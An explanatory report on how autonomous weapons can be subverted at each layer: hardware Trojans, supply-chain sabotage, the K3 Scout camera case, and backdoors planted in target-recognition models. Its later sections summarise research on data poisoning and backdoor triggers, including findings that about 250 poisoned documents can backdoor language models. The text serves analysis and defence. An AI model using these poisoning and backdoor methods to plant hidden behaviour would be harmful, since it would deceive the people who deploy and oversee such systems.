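# How autonomous weapons can be subverted at each layer, and how each layer is defended

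## What are the layers of an autonomous weapon?

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Such weapons may fly, sail, drive or stand guard at a fixed post. They all combine sensors, computers, software, usually some radio equipment, and a means of doing harm, and people design, buy, program and launch them. An enemy can shoot an autonomous weapon down like any other, but can also stop it, mislead it or turn it to another purpose by interfering with one of its parts or one of these people. A layer is one level of the system at which an attack can take place, such as hardware, software, data link, sensors or command. The attack surface is all the points that an adversary can affect.

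There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American definition, set out in a directive, has barely changed since 2012, although the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. It depends only on who or what picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank objects, time its shot and home in on the target, as long as an operator has chosen the individual target or specific group. One particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because they pick their own targets even though a person can break off the engagement.

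The line is less sharp in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones could then hunt for single tanks and still be attacking a group that a human selected. A weapon's capabilities don't settle its category either. The American arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final call on each strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Such a restriction may exist only in software or standing orders. In that case, anyone who can change the software or the orders can change what sort of weapon it is.

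### One engagement, from search to strike

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy has been able to attack radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In *Post-Westgate SWAT*, the Nairobi security analyst Nyagudi (2013) splits targeting into seven stages: search, acquisition, designation, tracking, lock-on, launch and strike, and damage assessment. As a hypothetical example, a loitering munition could carry a thermal camera and target armoured vehicles.

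Long before launch, chip makers, programmers, the people who collect and label training images, shippers and maintenance crews all handle some part of the weapon. Together they form its supply chain. Some of what they supply is firmware, which is software stored in a hardware component to control how that component works. Later a commander decides what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and an operator loads those limits. The Department of Defense requires the weapon to be designed so that if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it breaks off or gets further input from an operator.

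In flight, a navigation module estimates the weapon's position, typically by combining satellite signals with inertial navigation, which calculates position from on-board measurements of acceleration and rotation. A thermal camera converts heat into numbers. A recognition program, often a model trained on many labelled images, uses those numbers to produce a label and a confidence score, such as "armoured vehicle" at 0.93. Targeting software then compares the label, confidence score and position with the limits the operator loaded.

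The next step depends on the category of weapon. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person must have chosen the target, so the software may have to send the picture back and wait for that choice. Autonomous and operator-supervised weapons continue without waiting, but a person can stop an operator-supervised weapon if the link between them works. If nothing stops the engagement, the software sends digital signals to the actuators, the motors and switches that move the fins and set off the warhead. Another sensor has to assess the damage, because the explosion destroys the munition.

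Each step in this sequence uses the output of the previous step. The targeting software receives only a label and a number for the vehicle, so a false value that enters early can be treated as true at every later step, up to the warhead.

An autonomous weapon may also have a data link, the channel that carries commands, data or software between the weapon and its controllers. Nyagudi expected weapons to rely heavily on this link because he thought on-board computers would never be enough and the hard problems would go to a command centre. Designers would then have to make the link tamper-proof. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that software above the individual drones should also count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a human operator. In Ukraine, such software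 already merges sensor feeds and helps to coordinate the fight. Under the proposed definition, the attack surface would include computers far from the explosive.

### Nyagudi's eight layers

Nyagudi's monograph divides an autonomous weapon into layers and describes an attack on each. Layers 1 to 6 are inside the main vehicle, which he calls the mother-ship. Layer 7, the "force field", is whatever the vehicle projects into its surroundings to measure or control something, such as radio waves, sonar, laser light or even gases. Layer 8 consists of smaller vehicles that the mother-ship releases, such as crawling robots that a drone drops to look inside a building.

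| Layer | Function | Attack that Nyagudi assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tactical objectives | The outcomes that owners or users want from the weapon | Physical or mental attacks on programmers and commanders |
| 2. Automated control options | The available methods for reaching those outcomes | Sabotage in hardware, software or firmware at procurement |
| 3. Implementing heuristics | The rules that choose a method and carry it out | Malicious code that enters over data links |
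| 4. Digital signals | The signals that put the choice into effect | Electromagnetic pulse and microwave attacks |
| 5. Hardware | The circuits that carry signals from sensors and to actuators | Direct attacks, kinetic or not, on sensors and actuators |
| 6. Sensors and actuators | The parts that perceive and act on the surroundings | Implanted sabotage; loss of credibility among users and owners |
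| 7. Force field | Radio, sonar, laser and other emissions | Jamming, interference and decoys |
| 8. Subordinate vehicles | Smaller devices that extend the weapon's reach | Everything from Layers 1 to 7 |

Nyagudi published the work himself. He calls it peer-reviewed on the title page and names one reader, from the Directorate of Police Reforms of the Kenya Police Service. He describes the framework as theoretical and offers no tests of the attacks or of defences against them. The framework can therefore be judged only on its logic, some of which fails.

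The clearest error is in Layer 5. This layer consists of the hardware that carries signals, but the attacks listed for it strike sensors and actuators, which belong to Layer 6. Layer 6 is paired with implanted sabotage and a loss of credibility, neither of which has any special connection with sensors. Moving each attack down a row would help a little, because direct attacks would then be paired with sensors, and the electromagnetic pulse, a short burst of energy that induces harmful currents in electronics, would be paired with the hardware it damages. But implanted sabotage would then be paired with the radio field, which makes no sense.

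Sabotage at procurement is harder to assign to a single layer. Nyagudi lists it only under Layer 2, but someone with access to the supply chain could compromise any layer by altering a circuit, a camera, a radio, the rules that choose an action, one of the smaller vehicles, or the planning software commanders use to set their objectives. Malicious code is also hard to place, because it arrives by radio, in Layer 7, and acts in Layer 3. Nyagudi classifies it by the layer where it acts, but classifies jamming by the layer where it enters.

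A recent survey of robots that run on large AI models offers a way out. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write an attack as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is the first trust boundary that the attacker breaks, M the method, P the path through later components and E the final effect. They classify by B₀ alone. If a malicious instruction makes a robot move dangerously, the attack surface is the instruction channel, and the motors merely show the result. A model backdoor, behaviour planted in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, belongs to the supply chain even if the trigger is something that the camera sees months later. They also separate an object or text that the attacker places in the scene, and that the sensor reports correctly, from light or sound that corrupts the sensor's own reading.

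Under this rule, the malicious code in Nyagudi's table belongs to the data link, and the software is part of its path. Sabotage belongs to the supply chain, whichever component carries it. The survey covers robots, not weapons, so it cannot confirm which of these attacks would work on a weapon, but it does expose a gap in the table. Nyagudi discusses machine learning at several points, but none of his eight entries covers the data used to train a recognition model.

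His central claim holds even with the rows rearranged. He reasons that a weapon with some independence forces an adversary to design a specific attack for a specific layer, so each layer needs its own built-in countermeasure. For example, message authentication, a cryptographic check that a message came from a holder of the key and was not altered, does not protect against a plywood decoy tank, and shielding a circuit from microwaves does not stop a programmer who has taken a bribe.

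One counter-measure per layer is better read as a minimum, because a later defence may stop an attack that gets past the first. Nyagudi sketches a counter-measure that serves several layers at once. It uses autopilot modules of different designs, spread around the vehicle, with circuits that reject absurd readings and pass on only high-confidence values. This could cope with one broken or tampered module but not with a flaw that all the modules share, which is the reason to build them differently.

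### The Pentagon's list of failures

The Department of Defense's glossary entry for "failure", written with safety in mind, gives a similar list: human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy action and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Jamming means overwhelming a wanted signal with stronger interference. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. A decoy is a fake target built to deceive the enemy.

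Supply-chain sabotage, attacks through software, jamming and decoys appear on both lists. Nyagudi's list omits spoofing but includes electromagnetic pulse, microwaves and pressure on commanders, which the department does not name, though its phrase about other enemy action would cover them. Human Rights Watch points out that the department's 2023 text repeats the causes of failure from the 2012 version, which came out a year before Nyagudi's monograph, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation.

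The department lists accidents and attacks together, unlike Nyagudi's table. This makes sense because a commander whose weapon has just struck the wrong vehicle may not know whether a bug or an enemy was responsible. The entry also covers "actual or perceived" loss of function. Nyagudi's item about credibility fits better here than in his table, since an army that no longer trusts a weapon may not use it, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The department adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. A counter-measure that made a weapon hold its fire at every doubtful reading would prevent unintended engagements but make the weapon useless.

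### Disabling, deceiving and taking control

Attacks differ in their goal as well as in where they enter. Disabling a weapon means keeping it from doing its job, for instance by burning out a circuit, blinding a camera or cutting a link it needs. Deceiving it means leaving it working as designed but on false information, so that it strikes a decoy or flies to the wrong place. Taking control means making it run the attacker's commands or code.

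A disabled weapon is mostly a loss to its owner, although a drone that drops out of the sky can still hurt someone. Deceiving a weapon can cause what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A weapon under enemy control could attack the side that launched it. Attacks on any one layer can have more than one of these effects. For example, sabotage in the supply chain might make a component fail, output false values or accept an outsider's commands.

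Deception and control also overlap. Liu and colleagues observe that an adversary may not need to reach a robot's motor controller, because false information that the model relies on can lead the system to produce the behaviour the adversary wants. Someone who feeds a weapon a false position may be able to steer it without sending any commands. The most workable way to distinguish deception from control is by whose commands and code the weapon is running. If they are still the owner's, the attack is deception, however much the attacker has shaped the outcome.

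Official wording on control has become vaguer. The 2012 directive called for systems robust enough to limit failures that might make a weapon strike the wrong target or lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 version dropped those words. An official said at a briefing that the change was for technical accuracy and that the term "control" had raised questions about its meaning. Under the current text, designers must still allow for unauthorised parties interfering with a system's operation. But interference could mean any of the three effects, while the older phrase specified loss of control, which an owner would probably fear most.

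### Evidence from drones that still have pilots

Most documented cases of subversion concern remotely piloted or partly autonomous drones. According to CSIS, the typical drone in Ukraine and Russia depends on a continuous link to a human operator. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its on-board camera, takes a crew of three to six people to hit one target. The paper is inconsistent about whether more autonomous weapons are in service. It states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The latter claim refers to the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. Just Security traces that account to Ukrainian intelligence.

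Other well-known cases are no clearer. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, but operators had picked the final targets on their screens. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

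How well evidence from piloted weapons applies to autonomous ones depends on the part. A satellite receiver, camera or circuit board responds to interference in the same way whether a person or software picks the target, so findings about components should transfer fairly well. Findings about communication links transfer less well, because a piloted drone that loses its link loses its pilot, while an autonomous weapon may carry on. A long record of jammed drones is therefore a poor guide to how often jamming would stop an autonomous weapon, and may overstate it. Evidence about decoys probably understates how well they would work. A pilot watching the video may notice that a tank casts the wrong shadow or never moves, but a weapon that selects its own targets has nobody watching, so a decoy that fails against pilots could still work against it.

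## Can hardware or firmware be sabotaged before delivery?

An autonomous weapon contains parts from many companies, most of which also sell to civilians. The Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Pentagon has become "a far less influential buyer" in a global electronics market. The board's task force came across what may have been failed attacks on critical weapons through malicious insertions in their components, according to CyberScoop. The task force could not tell whether such attempts were widespread.

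A part can be untrustworthy in several ways. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit. Firmware, the stored software that runs a circuit, can be altered without changing the circuit itself. A counterfeit part is a fake, such as an old chip that a dealer has cleaned and relabelled as new. The dealer usually wants money, and the danger is that the chip fails early. An undeclared communication function is an ability to send or receive data that the supplier never mentioned. It may be a leftover maintenance feature or a spying tool, and the traffic can look the same in both cases. The task force linked counterfeiting to sabotage because a supply chain that lets in counterfeits can also let in malicious parts.

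### From chip design to acceptance

The processor in a loitering munition's thermal camera starts as code that describes how data moves through the circuit. Software converts the code into a list of logic gates and then into a physical layout. An intruder in the design firm's computers, one of the firm's employees, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could add a few gates. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating such additions, explains that attackers often put them in small modules where signals rarely change and tests cover little. The design firm's reviewers have the best chance of noticing them because they can read the code and know what each module is for.

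Most chip designers then send the layout to an outside factory, called a foundry. The threat to conventional chips often arises at this stage, according to *Quantum Trojan Insertion* (2025). Someone at the foundry could change the layout before production, and a review of the original code would not reveal the change. The design firm could still detect it by cutting open finished chips and comparing them with its layout, or by measuring their power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions.

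A camera maker buys a chip, solders it to a board with memory and perhaps a radio module, and loads the firmware. A distributor could substitute a counterfeit part, and a worker on the assembly line could add a component or load different firmware. Altered firmware could affect much of a drone's behavior. According to *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025), firmware connects a drone's hardware to its higher-level programs and carries out the flight-control algorithms. The camera maker can X-ray its boards and compare the installed firmware with a master copy, but neither check protects the buyer if the camera maker is the saboteur.

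At integration, the weapon's manufacturer connects the camera to the power supply, the on-board network and the targeting software. Its staff could tamper with any of these. They know the camera is going into a weapon, but it reaches them as a closed unit with a data sheet, so they mostly see its inputs and outputs. They might notice if it draws too much current or sends data to an unfamiliar address.

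Finally, the armed forces' acceptance testers check the whole weapon against the contract. They would spot a blurred picture, but they would spot strange network traffic only if someone had told them to look for it. The supply chain continues after that, since spare parts and new firmware keep arriving for as long as the weapon is in service. According to Defense Daily, the Defense Science Board found that the plans for protecting weapons against supply-chain threats did not carry over well into this period.

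So there may be nobody who can read the circuit and also knows that it will end up in a weapon. Attackers can also lack this knowledge. If a foundry worker alters a standard camera chip, all the altered chips may end up in doorbells rather than munitions. But anyone who handles a chip designed for a particular missile knows where it is going.

### Why a dormant change passes the tests

A hardware Trojan typically has a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates under a rare condition, and the payload then changes what the circuit does. *TrojanLoC* lists four possible effects: the chip performs a different function, leaks information, stops working or works less well. Until the trigger activates, the chip can give the right output in every test.

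Suppose the trigger is one particular combination of n input bits. There are 2ⁿ combinations, as *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) points out. If a tester tries N of them at random, the chance of hitting the trigger at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ

which is roughly N/2ⁿ when N is much smaller than 2ⁿ. A machine that runs a billion tests a second would need about four seconds on average to find a 32-bit trigger. For a 64-bit trigger it would need about 585 years. Some triggers also require a sequence of inputs or a condition in the surroundings, in which case even trying every combination once might not be enough. Real testers don't pick their inputs at random, of course. They take many of them from the specification, but a saboteur can read the specification too.

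Testing also has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), also known as Instruction 5200.44, defines assurance as confidence that a system functions "as intended, and only as intended". Functional tests check whether a part works as intended, but to show that it does nothing else, testers would have to rule out everything else it might do.

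Other methods examine the circuit itself. Software can search the list of gates for suspicious clusters, such as ones that combine unusually many inputs and have a path to an output. That requires the design files, which the buyer of a finished camera rarely has, and it cannot catch a change that the foundry made afterwards. Measurements of power, timing and emissions work on finished chips, but *Quantum Trojan Insertion* concedes that Trojans built to stay dormant or to mimic legitimate functions remain a serious challenge. Firmware is easier to check, since an inspector can often read it out and compare it with a reference copy, but the reference copy may itself be corrupted. The security specialist Flack, in *Blind spot*, cites SolarWinds, where attackers compromised a trusted software update.

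Sabotage may go unrecognised even after it has worked. According to CyberScoop, the Defense Science Board warned that a well-made malicious insertion can look like a design flaw when it acts. An army whose munition dives into an empty field will probably suspect a bug. The scarcity of confirmed Trojans in weapons is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare, since competent sabotage could be common and still seldom be identified.

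### The K3 Scout cameras

The best-documented recent case concerns a communication function on the K3 Scout, an 8.4-metre uncrewed boat built by the British firm Kraken Technology Group. The Royal Navy bought 20 of them for about £12 million to begin Project Beehive, its programme to field such boats. Press accounts describe them as surveillance vessels, so they are autonomous military vehicles but not weapons in the strict sense. An autonomous weapon could easily carry the same commercial cameras, though.

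In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that cameras on the boats had been sending "heartbeat" signals to an internet address in China. These short automatic messages confirm that a device is online and working. The Ministry of Defence told TWZ (*Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*) that a routine cyber vulnerability assessment had found "an issue" with one of the boats' sub-systems. The ministry then investigated and found no evidence that anyone had accessed or compromised its data or systems, or that any data had left them.

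Kraken had bought the cameras from an unnamed supplier, which the ministry said had given assurances about security. Kraken called the cameras "NDAA-compliant", a reference to American defence legislation that restricts parts from certain manufacturers, and admitted that they had "a small number of components" from outside the United Kingdom. After a full audit with the Navy, the company was confident that no sensitive information had leaked and that any potential vulnerabilities had been closed. The Telegraph also reported that the ministry had disconnected the cameras from the internet. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Singsit (2026), in *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras*.

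The Telegraph reported the heartbeats and the Chinese address, relying on an unnamed defence source. The ministry's statement mentions neither. Both accounts can be true, because the ministry may not regard a heartbeat as its data, as TWZ suggests. An intelligence service might still find the signal useful. A security consultant argues in TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain* that heartbeats can show when a device comes online, how long it stays on and whether its use follows a pattern. They can also carry location information, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The boats had reportedly been close to sensitive meetings of senior special forces personnel, and the cameras may have stayed active when the boats were off, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked cameras found in UK Navy drones, spark security alarm*.

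Alicia Kearns, the opposition's shadow security minister, went further, claiming that the cameras had recorded special forces' faces, training and operations, with data flowing back to Chinese addresses. The TechRadar article finds no public evidence that the incident exposed personnel, locations or movements, and the ministry's findings don't support her claim. It is not publicly known who made the component or why it contacted China. Manufacturers sometimes use heartbeats to keep track of their products, so the signal alone doesn't show hostile intent. The published statements don't establish whether the connection could also carry data inwards, such as new firmware, which would matter more for a weapon.

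The Telegraph's source said that "we have lost confidence in the platform", but the Navy still seems to have confidence in it. *Saab receives radar contract from Royal Navy* (Naval Today, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded a £15 million contract in November 2026 for radars to fit to the K3 Scout. *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in December the Navy announced the first launch and recovery of a K3 Scout from a warship.

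A security assessment of the equipment itself caught the problem. Neither the supplier's assurances nor the cameras' compliance with American rules, if Kraken is right that they complied, had revealed it. The assessment also seems to have come late. TWZ dates the boats' entry into service to March 2026, and Dee, in *Royal Navy and QinetiQ preparing Kraken K3 Scout USV for deployment*, describes preparations in June to send them to the Strait of Hormuz. If the camera had contained something destructive, a check on boats already in use might have been too late.

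### Pagers and goggles

Attackers have also used procurement to deliver explosives. In September 2024, pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members blew up across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two waves killed dozens of people and injured thousands, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged that he had approved the operation. In February 2025, Russian media reported that goggles delivered to Russian drone pilots had contained hidden explosives, but this account is much less firmly established.

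The pagers worked normally in everyday use, which was in effect a long functional test, so an inspector who only switched one on would have missed the change. Finding it would have required taking devices apart and comparing them with ones from a source the attacker could not have reached. The case shows that an attacker can get altered devices to a buyer with every reason to be suspicious, but not that anyone can plant a Trojan in a weapon's processor, because an explosive charge is a far cruder addition.

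### Wyatt on losing the human check

Wyatt (2023), a researcher at RAND Australia, examines the use of such parts in weapons without an operator in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. A soldier can notice that a rifle scope is misaligned, or that the supposed target is a civilian aircraft. Without an operator to correct errors, the weapon's reliability and safety depend entirely on its manufactured components. Wyatt groups the resulting risks into geostrategic, technological and economic ones.

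A country that depends on one source for a critical part, such as advanced chips from Taiwan, can lose its supply in a blockade and has to accept the supplier's terms. Spreading orders over several countries reduces this dependence but gives more companies the chance to leak designs or tamper with parts. A country that makes the key components itself is still at risk, because an adversary can interfere with the raw materials.

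One technological risk Wyatt stresses is that AI becomes obsolete quickly. Armies therefore want to buy faster, but procurement is slow partly to prevent corruption in defence contracts, and shortening it makes corruption easier. Complex supply chains also make it hard to hold every supplier to the same standard. The economic risks include volatile prices, the cost of vetting and keeping specialists, and foreign investment. A hostile state can buy into a promising start-up and gain access to its technology without appearing on a list of suppliers.

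Wyatt's main example is the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon discovered a Chinese-made alloy in its supply chain. Wyatt notes that this was only an alloy, and the danger was that the firm might supply faulty parts or refuse to supply any. A compromised company that handled training data or basic code could do more harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a model, and might leave no trace.

Wyatt gives a broad introduction without tests, and he groups embargoes and price rises, which can leave an army without weapons, with sabotage, which can make a weapon hit the wrong target. His point about the missing human is the most useful one for judging sabotage, although an operator can't see a dormant Trojan any better than a computer can. The operator may notice a symptom, such as a munition turning the wrong way, when there might still be time to abort. Autonomy removes that chance, which makes checks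 before delivery more valuable.

### What the counter-measures miss and cost

Instruction 5200.44 requires American programmes to buy certain chips from trusted suppliers, which the Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits and reviews every year. The rule covers integrated circuits custom-designed and custom-built for important military systems or for a specific military use. It makes sense to protect these chips, because a saboteur who handles one has the best idea of where it will end up. But the accreditation requirement doesn't cover commercial parts, such as the processor in an ordinary camera. Commercial parts in critical roles fall under looser duties, including intelligence checks on suppliers, testing, and extra attention to parts that many systems share.

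The rule also lets the head of the military department or agency approve another supplier, after weighing the risks, if no trusted one is available. Such exceptions may be hard to avoid, since accreditation shrinks the pool of suppliers, which tends to raise prices and lengthen waits. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) summarises an earlier recommendation that the Pentagon work out which classes of circuit need trusted sources and how many it needs. Accreditation covers a company and its processes, but a bribed employee there could still do damage.

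Provenance records are meant to trace parts further down the supply chain. A bill of materials lists the hardware and software components inside a product, including the components of components. The Pentagon instruction also provides for software that maps suppliers and monitors those below the main contractor. Such records help most when someone discovers a bad part and needs to know which weapons contain it. They are less useful for finding the bad part in the first place, because they depend on what suppliers declare, go out of date whenever a manufacturer swaps a component or changes the firmware, and don't show whether an accurately listed chip contains a Trojan.

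Even basic supply records can be missing. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026), a British defence minister said in April 2026 that the armed forces use Chinese goods but that the ministry holds no central figure for their share of consumable equipment. Complete records would carry their own risk, because a full bill of materials would list everything that goes into a sensitive system in one file that an enemy would want to steal. Wyatt sees some value in a fragmented supply chain because no single supplier then has all of that knowledge.

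Bans based on country of origin are hard to enforce. Britain does not buy Chinese-made drones for operations, but the ministry won't disclose the share of Chinese components in the drones it does buy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2025). A ban on finished Chinese drones doesn't cover a Chinese chip in a camera on a British boat. If Kraken's cameras complied with the American restrictions, a ban on certain manufacturers let through a component that contacted China. Banning all Chinese components would close that gap but would be far more expensive. China is the main supplier of magnets, semiconductors, sensors and batteries, according to Sega's *Британски дронове пращали данни в Китай*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. Replacing a single part can mean redesigning hardware, rewriting software and repeating tests and certification, which is especially hard for start-ups,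 according to the TechRadar article.

A part's country of origin is only a rough guide to its danger, because a Chinese bolt can't transmit anything and a saboteur can work in a friendly country. The TechRadar article proposes ranking parts by whether they can see, process data, communicate on their own or change their behaviour through new firmware. By that standard, a networked camera should be inspected closely wherever it comes from. However, the ranking depends on somebody knowing what each part can do, and an undeclared function won't be on the data sheet.

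Sample inspection means taking apart some of the delivered units or testing them much more thoroughly than the rest. If every camera has the same altered design, one specimen is enough, provided that the inspector recognises the change. If only some units are bad, the inspector may need to examine many. In a large delivery where a fraction p is bad, a random sample of k units misses all the bad ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When one unit in a hundred is bad, a sample of 50 misses them about 60 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 299 units. Taking apart that many cheap cameras is inconvenient, but taking apart that many missile seekers would use up much of the order.

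Monitoring for unexpected traffic is the check best suited to the K3 Scout's problem. Testers put the equipment on an isolated network, list every address it should contact and investigate anything else. They can do this without knowing what is inside the camera, and it costs much less than replacing the camera. Designers can also restrict each part's connections in advance, for example by leaving out the internet route for a camera that only needs to pass pictures to the computer beside it. This means losing some conveniences, such as remote maintenance, and engineers have to review the list of addresses after every update.

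Monitoring misses anything that stays silent during the test or uses a radio channel nobody is watching. It also misses a Trojan that only shuts down the processor or distorts the picture, because it can do so without sending a message. Munitions are harder to monitor than a patrol boat, which is in use for weeks at a time and produces plenty of traffic to study, because a loitering munition may spend years switched off in a crate and then fly once.

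## Can the target-recognition model be corrupted in training?

A loitering munition with genuine chips and clean firmware can still attack the wrong target if someone has tampered with the model that labels what its camera sees. The model is mostly a long list of numbers that training software has set by working through example images, so an inspector who opens the file won't find a line that reads "ignore vehicles with this mark".

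A road-sign classifier is a harmless example. Its developers collect perhaps 50,000 photographs, and people label each one "stop", "speed limit" and so on. The classifier combines a photograph's pixel values with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce a score for every label. Training software measures how far the scores are from the given label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. It is looking for the weights θ that minimise the average error

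L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of the N photographs, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the classifier's scores and ℓ the size of the error. Nothing in the formula tests whether a label is true.

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li et al., 2025) defines data poisoning as injecting malicious data into the training set so that the model learns incorrect associations. An attacker who mislabels thousands of signs at random will make the classifier less accurate on every kind of sign. The developers will probably notice when they test it on photographs they have set aside, unless the attacker mislabelled those too.

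A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker adds a small yellow square to some photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". If these make up a fraction π of the data, training minimises

L = (1 − π) L_clean + π L_poisoned

A large network can achieve low error on both the clean photographs and those with the yellow square added, because the square never appears in the clean ones. It learns to recognize road signs as well as before, and also learns to label a sign with a yellow square as "speed limit".

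Gu and colleagues introduced this attack in *BadNets* in 2017. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that the BadNets classifiers did well on test data but mislabelled images with a simple visual trigger, such as a mark on a stop sign. The backdoor could also survive transfer learning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a new task.

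### Other ways to plant a backdoor

An attacker who can't reach the training images but can reach the finished model can alter its weights directly. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in the architecture, the program that determines how the weights combine. A backdoor can also come from a pre-trained model, which developers often start from because training from scratch takes a lot of data and computing. In an attack called BadEncoder, researchers corrupted a general-purpose image model, and the backdoor carried over to models built on it for several tasks. A weapons maker could therefore collect its own vehicle images carefully and still inherit a backdoor from a model it downloaded.

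The trigger may also be something ordinary. In a semantic backdoor, the attacker leaves the photographs unaltered but mislabels those that contain, for example, a red car. This is stealthier but seems to work less often. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition built around one image classifier with 16 planted behaviours. The four patch triggers, such as a smiley face, worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 43 per cent for the eight everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair.

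A backdoor trigger could make a weapon's model classify an enemy's vehicles as harmless, or something harmless as a target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial attacks, which use crafted patterns to fool an uncorrupted model.

### Why the accuracy score hardly moves

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on images that were not in its training data. If none of 10,000 test photographs contains the yellow square, the test won't trigger the backdoor, and adding more photographs without the square doesn't help.

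Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the effect of a backdoor exactly for a very simple network that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the points in one class and mislabels them. Accuracy on clean data changes only by order π², so halving the poisoned share cuts the change to about a quarter.

They also calculated how strong the trigger must be for the attack to succeed. In a model that cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the trigger strength α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, α must grow only in proportion to π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Small networks trained on digits, clothing and simple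 photographs showed the same advantage for the attacker. An auditor who uses the older π^(−1/2) rule would expect a sparse backdoor to need a conspicuous trigger and might overlook a faint one.

The hidden trigger resembles a hardware Trojan's, but two differences help the defender. A chip's trigger may be one exact combination of bits, whereas a sticker of slightly the wrong shape can often still set off a model. The defender can also calculate which small change to an image would push the scores towards "speed limit", make that change, and repeat, which is much faster than guessing.

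### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger training dataset makes a language model harder to poison. Researchers had long measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that size offered some protection, since most attackers could not supply even 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and used proportionally more text for the larger models.

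Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to write normally until the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they were added during fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts an already trained model.

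Nobody has shown that the same holds for the vision models a weapon would use, and the available figures look less favourable to the attacker. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports tests of a common type of image classifier on three collections of small pictures. Poisoning less than 1 per cent of the training images generally failed, and at 1 per cent some backdoors worked only 40 to 70 per cent of the time. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about pictures, a simple patch worked every time at 1 per cent and never at 0.1 per cent. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that did poorly at 1 per cent became reliable at about 5 per cent.

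These results don't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the experiments varied the share of poisoned images instead of keeping their number fixed while adding clean ones. The attack may fail at 0.1 per cent of 50,000 photographs because 50 poisoned images are too few, just as 100 documents were too few for the language models. Seddik and Seddik consider their theory consistent with the language-model finding, but it predicts that a fixed number of poisoned images would need a gradually stronger trigger as the dataset grows.

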